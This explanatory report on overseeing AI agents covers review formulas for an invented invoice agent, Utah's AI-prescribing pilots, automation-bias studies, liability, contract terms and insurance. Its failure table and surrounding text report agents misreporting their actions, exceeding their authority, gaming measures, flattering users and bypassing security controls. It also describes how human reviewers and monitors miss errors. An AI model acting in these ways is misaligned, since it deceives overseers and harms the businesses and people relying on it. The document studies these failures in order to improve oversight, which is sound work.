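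The same thing can happen with a much better agent. If clerks review everything and catch six of the invented agent's ten wrong payments a month, the company sees four. If the agent got worse and made 25, and the clerks caught the same share, the company would see ten, the number it originally expected with no review. Under its reliance conditions, the company will stop using the agent after nineteen wrong payments in a month. If it counts only the errors the clerks miss, the agent would have to make about 48 before the company stopped. The company therefore has to record what the agent proposed before a clerk changed it, and include the errors the clerks caught in its count.

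Rearranging the formula gives the share of the work that people must review to reach a target:

share reviewed ≥ (target − raw quality) ÷ ((1 − raw quality) × catch rate)

If the invented company wants 99.7% of payments to be right, clerks must review 0.002 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or two-thirds, of them. For 99.9%, they would have to review 133%, which is impossible, so the company would need a better agent, better reviewers or a lower target. This calculation is worth doing before anyone promises a customer or a regulator that human review will ensure a certain accuracy.

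The formula counts errors without considering how much money each one loses. Reviewing the 100 largest invoices would reduce wrong payments only from 10 to about 9.2 a month, but it would more than halve the loss. A company that followed the error count alone would divide its clerks' time among many small bills.

Azevedo's full solution also recommends how much of each kind of work to delegate under oversight. The amount peaks where the agent is right about 75% of the time, because review adds little when the agent is nearly always right and cannot make up for an agent that is usually wrong. Below any ceiling the organisation sets, the agent would get over four times as much of the work it does with 75% accuracy as of the work it does with 99.5% accuracy. This may be sensible for allocating reviewers, but it is an odd basis for choosing which payments to delegate.

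Another formula estimates how long an agent can run before people need to intervene. It divides the margin between achievable and required quality by the rate at which quality declines, adjusting for the complexity of the work. If the hypothetical agent starts with an error rate of 0.5%, and the rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, it can run for ten months before reaching a limit of 1%. The formula works for gradual decline, but a model update could use up the whole margin at once.

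Azevedo tested the model in simulations built on its own assumptions and on a partly reconstructed software workflow, but not in a working business. The simulations kept the reviewers' catch rate fixed and did not compare the method with strong alternatives. The advice on allocating work therefore needs better evidence, but the warning about masking does not depend on those tests because it follows from simple arithmetic.

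### Loosening the checks in Utah

Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne. The pilot loosens human review in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
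|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews them afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample afterwards |

Published accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, cites the company's description, in which a physician reviews every second-stage case at least weekly and a 10% sample each month in the third stage. Physicians also review every third-stage case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated. A monthly review could leave a new fault unnoticed for four times as long as a weekly one.

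To move to the next stage, Nolla must do more than treat enough patients. Lund reports that the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The system must also reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all the parties must sign a written amendment to change the plan, which guards against authority creep. The agreement runs for twelve months and makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system.

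Two other Utah pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Legion Health's pilot also starts with clinicians reviewing 250 requests. Warning signs such as suicidality, mania or pregnancy send a case to a clinician immediately, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Renewing a prescription may be an easier decision than starting one, but Doctronic's list includes drugs for hypertension, diabetes and depression. A longer period of full review makes sense because a mistake with these drugs could do more harm than a badly chosen acne cream.

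Nolla's conditions are good, but the first stage can provide only limited evidence. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%, which would still allow up to 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%.

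Masking affects these measures differently. The agreement rate is based on the AI's own proposals, so it is evidence of what the AI would do alone. The absence of adverse events in the first stage reflects the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians can stop a harmful prescription before it reaches the patient. The record of adverse events starts to show how safe the AI is without prior approval only in the second stage, when the AI issues prescriptions directly.

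Agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but a physician may accept a suggestion without thinking it the best choice. The comparison would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer. They should also record how serious each disagreement is, because preferring a different cream matters much less than spotting an allergy the AI missed. Four weeks may be too short to tell whether a treatment has worked.

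### Loosening the checks on the invoice agent

The invented company could use similar stages once its agent has passed the trial. At first, clerks would approve every payment. This would cost more than the Hand formula requires in the long run, but it would show whether the 100 largest invoices account for 70% of the loss. If they do, and the agent's uncorrected error rate stays within the limit, the clerks could approve only the large payments in advance and check the rest during the two-day hold. If the small invoices still cause little loss after a few months, the clerks could check only a sample of them.

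The last step makes the company's warning system less sensitive. A threshold of nineteen wrong payments no longer works when clerks check only about 105 small invoices a month. Three errors in the sample would be a reasonable new threshold, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce three or more in fewer than two months out of a hundred. But if the error rate quadrupled to 2%, the sample would contain fewer than three errors in about two months out of three, and the warning would not be triggered in those months even if the clerks caught every error.

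A sample of 400, with a threshold of six errors, would detect the same decline in about four out of five months. It would cost $1,200 a month instead of $315, but a fourfold rise in errors on the small invoices would add about $10,800 a month to the losses. The larger sample is therefore sensible for the first few months after the company loosens its checks and whenever the provider changes the model.

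## How well human checking works

The case for having clerks review the invoices was based on the assumption that they would catch the errors behind 60% of the loss. Recent experiments suggest that people often do much worse than that when they check an agent's work. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Another is that some mistakes are hard to see.

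### Earlier doubts about oversight

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people could not reliably provide the required oversight, and that requiring it could make matters worse by giving officials cover to adopt flawed systems. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their oversight would work before relying on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

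In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when the people were better at the task than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better, presumably because people could not tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. This is a problem for oversight because companies tend to delegate the work that agents do well.

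Most of those experiments concerned systems that advise on one decision at a time. Since 2025, researchers have also tested how well people check the finished work that agents hand back.

### Mistakes that nothing flags

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a mistake that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two it had a mistake the tests did not detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

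Participants fixed the undetected mistakes in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the ones they got wrong, so time was a better guide to success than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the undetected mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing a reviewer for its invoice agent should therefore give more weight to knowledge of accounts than to experience with agents.

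A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 undetected mistakes that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true rate could be much higher. It is still worrying for the invented company, whose agent makes one wrong payment in every 200, because a clerk who spends five minutes on each invoice would review correct payments for nearly 17 hours between errors.

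Feedback may help. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of undetected mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

Some people also trust tests too much outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

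People can miss an agent's errors even when its work is displayed more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested clearer displays in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. Six times the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

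The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected in a study this small. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. This is another reason to show an accounts clerk the purchase order and the bank details instead of the agent's description of what it did.

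The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI. A company that lets a clerk approve a payment with one click but requires a form to reject it has made it easier to approve a bad payment than to stop it.

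The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it than the other studies did. Several of those other studies paid online workers to judge matters they knew and cared little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

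It may also help if people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. Participants made their own identification first and then received advice that sometimes contradicted it. They switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The task was too different from reviewing code for a direct comparison, but it is easy to have reviewers answer first in other work. For example, a clerk could work out what the company owes before seeing what the agent proposes to pay.

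### What people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests in ordinary use, and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

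Because most requests are harmless and even an attentive user would approve them, a high approval rate does not prove that users aren't paying attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, which is better evidence of whether they check, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic tested attention directly by giving coding work to 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check refused 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so having them review what the check allowed would have added almost nothing.

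Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than developers are at work. The low stakes do not explain the decline within a session, because they were just as low at the start. But the testers who got through fifty requests may have been hastier from the start.

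Sixty-two per cent of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips approvals. A company that relies on prior approval should make sure its staff cannot switch it off.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

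Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it could be an improvement, since the approvals seem to catch little, but the data do not show how many mistakes the people watching missed. Some interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

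### Which failures people notice

Approval requests cover only what an agent asks about, and agents can go wrong in many other ways. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user did not expect, excluding cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the job. They sorted the reports into 23 kinds of failure in seven groups, shown here with invented examples involving the invoice agent.

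| Group of failures | Share of reports | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | Rechecks one invoice all night |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | Pays early when told to pay on the due date |
| Misreporting its actions, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | Reports a payment that never went through |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Changes a supplier's bank details without asking |
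| Overconfidence, flattery and similar faults | 6.8% | Calls a doubtful invoice certainly valid |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Sends one supplier's prices to another |
| Meeting the measure but missing the point | 1.9% | Marks disputed invoices as settled to clear the queue |

The shares show what people post about on Reddit, not how often each failure happens, because people can't post about failures they don't notice. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed scenarios of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. Bypassing security controls and exposing information were rated most serious. These ratings are opinions rather than tests of what people notice, but they suggest that a reviewer's record of caught failures will overrepresent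 trivial ones.

People also have trouble recalling an agent's failures without a prompt. When the researchers first asked participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only half gave a specific example that counted as one of these failures. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 81% of those who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. The invented company will learn more by asking its clerks whether the agent has ever said a payment went through when it hadn't than by asking whether the agent has caused any problems.

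When asked how they would prevent a repeat, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of suggestions). This is an easy way to address a misunderstanding, but it is a poor remedy when an agent oversteps its authority, because instructions alone do not enforce a limit.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019, Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest employee takes the blame for a system's failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, though that protects the people inside.

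In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *JOLT Digest*, Htin argues that people disengage when their only task is to watch a system that nearly always works. Htin's example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself when its software failed to classify a pedestrian correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The case is a less clear example than Htin suggests, because the driver's conduct was hard to defend even if people tend to disengage. But Uber had chosen a safeguard that depended on constant attention, and a court judging only the driver would not examine that choice.

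Workers also describe milder forms of the problem. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used at work. The doctors had the final say over the systems' recommendations, but at the banks, software approved or refused loans and the five workers interviewed had to tell the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Two branch managers said the software gave them little means of taking into account that an applicant's bankruptcy had followed a medical event or natural disaster.

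A recruiting director could overrule the software but had to justify doing so to colleagues. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This suggests that reviewers may see a mistake and approve it anyway, because a wrong rejection looks like their fault and a wrong approval looks like the system's. Experiments on attention would miss this cause of rubber-stamping.

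Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which people answer for outcomes they no longer decide. The researchers chose participants to provide contrasts, so the interviews cannot show how common the mismatch is. The systems in the study included loan underwriting and shift scheduling software, not agents built on language models. An agent that takes many steps between instructions would probably make the mismatch worse, because its supervisor sees less of how each outcome came about.

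### What weak review does to reasonable care

Reviewing all 2,000 invoices costs the invented company $6,000 a month, against an expected loss of $12,000. The review pays for itself only if

catch rate × $12,000 > $6,000

so the clerks have to catch more than half of the loss. If they did no better than the programmers or the paid testers, the review would cost more than it saved.

| Share of the loss that clerks catch | Loss averted | Gain or loss after paying for review |
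|---|---|---|
| 60%, the original assumption | $7,200 | $1,200 gain |
| 50% | $6,000 | None |
| 39%, as with undetected coding mistakes | $4,700 | $1,300 loss |
| 13.6%, as with the dangerous commands | $1,600 | $4,400 loss |

The last two rates come from programming and may not carry over to invoices. Invoices are easier to check than code, but errors are much rarer in them than in the programming study, which should make the errors easier to miss. Checking only the 100 largest invoices is safer because it costs $1,500 and pays for itself if clerks catch at least about 18% of the loss on them.

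Overrating the clerks can also lead a company to skip a better precaution. Suppose the company could still buy the automated second check that costs $4,000 a month and catches 80% of errors. If it believes that clerks already catch 60% of the loss, only $4,800 remains, and the second check would save $3,840. Learned Hand's formula does not require it. If the clerks really catch 39%, about $7,300 remains, the second check would save about $5,800, and leaving it out looks careless. (This assumes that the check is as good at finding the errors clerks miss as at finding the others.)

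The company can estimate how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did. If clerks catch 60 of 100 planted invoices, the company can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is between about 50% and 69%, which is just enough to justify reviewing everything. It would have to stop the planted invoices before the bank paid them. It should also spread them over several months, because a sudden run of errors would make the clerks more careful than usual and inflate the result. Promptly telling clerks about each planted invoice they missed might keep them more alert, if a recent failure affects them as it affected the programmers.

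Htin would turn this concern into a legal standard. The commentary argues that oversight laws require a person to be present when they should require that the person be able to oversee the system. Deployers would have a duty to design the reviewer's job around what people can actually do. For instance, a judge might have to enter reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, and a hospital would train its staff on how its diagnostic AI fails as well as how it works. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough to oversee, and if they couldn't, courts would presume negligence after an unexplained harm. Deployers and developers would both have to keep monitoring the system and report failures.

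Htin also describes cases where checking is hopeless, such as an AI that detects tumours from patterns no clinician can see. The burden of checking then "approaches infinity", which Htin thinks leaves the Hand formula void or the deployer free of liability. Neither conclusion follows, because the formula would excuse the hospital only from that check. The hospital would still need to consider other precautions, including a follow-up test or not using the system.

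The proposal is not law, and its duty on developers would change the usual burden of proof. The duty on deployers would be a smaller change. A trustee already has to choose a competent investment manager, and it would be odd if a company could choose a reviewer who had no realistic chance of spotting an error.

Even weak review has some value in deterring misconduct, creating a record and leaving someone answerable. A clerk who knows that a colleague will see every payment is less likely to slip in a false invoice, although this has no effect on the agent. Imperfect supervision can also prevent harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to trick people into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided them by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected,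 and they paid less attention to the rest of the page.

Cheap review can also be worthwhile when the possible loss is large. Suppose a clerk spends ten seconds on each approval, at a cost of ten cents, and would stop only 5% of the requests that would cause a $100,000 loss. The review still saves more than it costs, on average, if more than one request in 50,000 would cause such a loss. But each extra request may make the clerk less attentive to the next.

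A log that shows who approved each payment helps a company reconstruct an error, but it can also be used against the company. If the log shows a clerk approving 400 payments in ten minutes, it is good evidence that nobody reviewed them.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advise companies to name an accountable person for every decision, because courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. They also advise extending responsibility to the people who built and deployed the system. Naming one person is much easier than arranging that, and the clerk is the easiest person to name. The invented company would do better to name the finance director, who can change the agent's limits, hire another reviewer or switch the agent off.

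A company also can't simply replace its reviewers with software, because automated monitors have gaps too. Anthropic warns that its automated check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. A company that relies on an automated monitor should therefore test it with planted errors too.

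## Dividing the risk by contract, disclosure and insurance

Some wrong payments will get through however carefully a company limits and checks its agent. The invented company still expects to lose $5,280 a month if clerks review only the 100 largest invoices. Contracts and insurance mostly determine who pays for such losses, but they can also give that party a reason to prevent them.

### What standard terms offer

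Companies that buy access to a model usually get few promises about how well it will work. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is", without a warranty (a contractual promise about quality) that its outputs are accurate. Anthropic gives business customers an indemnity, meaning that it covers claims other people bring against them, but only for certain intellectual property claims. Its liability for anything else, including negligence, excludes lost profits and is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The customer has to judge where human review is appropriate. Barry writes in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major enterprise provider disclaims accuracy and that a cap of twelve months' fees is typical.

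Suppose the invented company buys its agent on similar terms for $500 a month. It could recover at most $6,000, or about 4% of the $144,000 that the agent's ordinary errors cost in a year. It would probably recover nothing, because the contract doesn't guarantee correct payments, so a wrong one wouldn't breach it.

Individuals get even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover no more than $120. The user must also indemnify Anthropic, without a similar cap, against claims arising from their use of the service.

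OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for their agents' actions and purchases, and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This includes giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If a payment goes wrong, the user has to raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider.

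Under this clause, the customer is judged mainly by the arrangements for delegation, much as a trustee is under trust law. But OpenAI wrote the clause to allocate responsibility to its customers, and it doesn't explain how much oversight is appropriate. An injured outsider could also cite the clause as evidence that the customer had agreed in writing to supervise the agent.

Firms that deal with other people's agents also put the risk on the deployer. The bank Chase holds the deployer responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it", according to terms quoted by the security company PromptArmor. Customers of the web hosting company Vercel agree to be "legally bound" by the acts of outside agents they connect to its services, according to terms archived by ConductAtlas. The retailer Target treats an agent's actions as the customer's own, the technology site SlashGear reports.

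These clauses go further than agency law, which normally binds people only to acts they authorised, appeared to authorise or later accepted. Heyneman could at least argue that he never authorised his agent to agree to a sponsorship in Davos, but that argument would probably fail under a clause like Chase's.

### What to settle before the agent starts

A deployer with some bargaining power can ask for more. The American law firm FKKS suggests indemnities for unauthorised actions by the agent, privacy violations and malfunctions, and expects contracts to cover audit rights and insurance. The invented company might ask the software house that sells the agent for the following.

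| Term | Invented request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | No more than 1% of permitted invoices paid wrongly in any month | Makes a poor error rate a breach of contract |
| Indemnity | Cover for outsiders' claims when the agent breaks a payment rule | The company cannot inspect the agent's code |
| Liability cap | $250,000 instead of twelve months' fees | Covers one month of a serious fault |
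| Logs | A copy of each proposed payment, with the model version | The company needs its own evidence |
| Model changes | Thirty days' notice and early access to the new version | Leaves time to repeat the trial |
| Reversal | A two-day hold on payments, and help recovering wrong ones | Most errors are cheaper to stop than to recover |

Each party should bear the losses it can prevent most cheaply. The software house can test an update before releasing it, so it should pay if an unannounced update makes the agent misread a tenth of the invoices and causes a $240,000 loss. The company knows its suppliers, so it should bear the cost of an out-of-date supplier file. If the software house had to reimburse every wrong payment, it would have to charge at least $12,000 a month to cover the expected losses, and the company would have less reason to check its invoices.

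Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that providers resist such terms because they cannot foresee how each customer will use their agents, and so cannot measure the risk they would be accepting. A narrow promise about one task is easier to price. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, notes that a firm selling agents can accept limited duties to its customers even if the developer of the underlying model accepts none. The firm then has to cover the difference itself, and a small software company may not have $250,000.

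Vendors will want conditions in return, and FKKS expects many to require human review. A vendor could then refuse to compensate a company whose clerks approve almost everything, on the ground that nobody had really reviewed the payment. OpenAI's indemnity for intellectual property claims already lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

### People who never signed

A contract between a deployer and its vendor cannot take away an outsider's rights. If the invented company pays the wrong account, it still owes the supplier, whatever the software house has promised. FKKS makes the same point about consumers and regulators, and adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent.

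Among those who do sign, the party least able to refuse the risk tends to bear it. A large bank can negotiate a higher liability cap, while a café owner using an agent to order stock has to accept the standard terms or go without. Anthropic's business terms also require arbitration and waive class actions, so a customer with a small loss may find a claim too expensive to pursue. Some laws limit what the stronger party can impose. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable.

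### Does a warning count as care?

Anthropic warns consumers that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" and tells them not to rely on any action without confirming its accuracy. Providers have good reason to give such warnings, because deployers cannot guard against a danger they don't know about, and FKKS expects claimants to sue vendors that fail to disclose an agent's limitations.

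The objection is that a general warning gives the deployer almost nothing to act on. The invented company already knows that its agent makes mistakes. If the vendor instead warned that the agent sometimes pays twice when the payment interface times out, the company could add a check for duplicates. Telling customers to confirm everything also conflicts with why people buy agents, which is to avoid redoing the work. Anthropic found that users approve more than nine in ten of Claude Code's requests.

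Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is worth only the harm it averts, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is worth nothing as a precaution, even if it helps the vendor in a contract dispute. American product liability law is similar. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products, a warning that would leave a significant risk in place is no substitute for a reasonable safer design. A warning can even count against the vendor, because it shows the vendor foresaw the type of harm.

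Deployers face the same problem when they pass a warning on to their own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misdescribed the rules for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the correct rules appeared elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A warning is therefore most persuasive as evidence of care when it names a specific failure and reaches someone who can act on it.

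### Suing the vendor directly

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can avoid responsibility because its customers make the final decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

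In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the plaintiff's main claims against Workday proceed (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by handing the decision to someone else. In an extract published by Mondaq, a legal news site, she contrasts Workday's tools with spreadsheets and email, to which nobody has "delegated responsibility". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

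The "agent" here is Workday, the company, rather than its software. *Agents Aren't Agents* reached a similar conclusion about who must be the legal agent behind an AI service. In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

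The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

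No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. The case is also of limited help with an invoice agent, because it relies on statutes that expressly cover employers' agents, and the remaining federal claims don't require proof of carelessness. It does show that a vendor can't count on plaintiffs suing only its customers. If Workday's argument about recruiters succeeds, vendors may have a reason to leave the final decision to their customers' staff, whether or not those staff check the software's recommendations.

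### Chains of agents

An agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, often from different companies. A company's invoice agent might send each document to one agent that reads it and another that checks the bank details. Standard terms can leave a gap in responsibility at each step. Anthropic, for example, accepts no responsibility for third-party features that business customers choose to use, and OpenAI tells users to rely only on third-party agents they "know and trust". The company cannot follow that advice if its agent chooses the other agents.

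Gabison and Xian apply the rules for human delegates to these chains. A company that carelessly chooses the first agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses badly among other agents, Gabison and Xian think the company is more likely to face a claim for negligent supervision. Making only the coordinating agent's provider liable would be simple, but would give the providers of the other agents no incentive to improve them.

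Courts could divide the loss in two ways. Suppose a client loses $10,000 because the reading agent misread an account number and the checking agent missed the mistake. A court that allowed the claim might attribute 60% of the fault to the reading agent's provider, 30% to the checking agent's provider and 10% to the invented company. If each paid only its share and the reading agent's provider was bankrupt, the client would recover $4,000. Under joint and several liability, the client could collect the full $10,000 from either of the other two, which would then have to try to recover anything above its own share from the other liable parties.

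Gabison and Xian expect courts to prefer joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes of a harm. This protects victims better, but it can leave a careful firm paying for a careless one, so they recommend that providers agree in advance on how to divide liability. They also consider that courts might go further, by inferring carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too opaque to examine, or by treating the use of groups of agents as a risky activity subject to strict liability.

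It is simpler for a deployer to make the system provider responsible for every agent it brings in, as a building contractor is responsible for subcontractors. The contract could also prohibit any agent not on an agreed list. English trust law restricts substitutes in a similar way.

### Insurance and certification

Insurers have started to treat AI losses separately from ordinary ones. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors and professional errors. Corey Gray and Jon Mills wrote in *Corporate Compliance Insights* in April that coverage was still catching up with AI risks.

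The invented company should check whether its insurance covers misdirected payments at all, as well as whether it has an AI exclusion. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would not cover this loss. Crime insurance might cover a payment to a fraudster, depending on its wording, but paying the wrong supplier by mistake is not a crime and, in most cases, does not lead to a claim by an outsider.

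Specialist policies fill some of these gaps. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The same year, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it combines with audits and insurance. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certified agents must undergo repeated technical tests, which suits software whose behaviour can change with an update.

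Insurance is a poor way to pay for frequent losses. Without payment caps, the fraud in the invoice example would cost $300,000 about once every five months, or $720,000 a year on average. An insurer would have to charge more than that to make a profit, whereas caps would prevent most of the loss. Insurance makes more sense for a rare loss that could ruin the company. With a 2% annual chance of a $1 million claim from a client, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year, and a small company might sensibly pay $30,000 a year for insurance against it.

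An underwriter pricing cover for the invoice agent would want much of the information the company needed for its reliance conditions, such as the error rate in the trial, the payment caps, who can stop the agent and how many planted errors the clerks catch. If insurers ask enough companies for the same safeguards, those safeguards could become customary. Something similar happened in cyber insurance, where many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects American courts to build the standard of reasonable care partly from industry practice and voluntary frameworks, since no single federal standard exists.

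Insurers' demands are still imperfect evidence of reasonable care. Insurers want to limit the claims they pay, so they may give less weight to harm to people whose losses the policy excludes, and they may favour safeguards that are easy to audit over those that work best. They also have few past claims involving agents to learn from. In American federal courts, a claimant cannot use a defendant's lack of liability insurance to prove negligence, but could probably offer the safeguards that insurers require of comparable firms as evidence of what those firms do.

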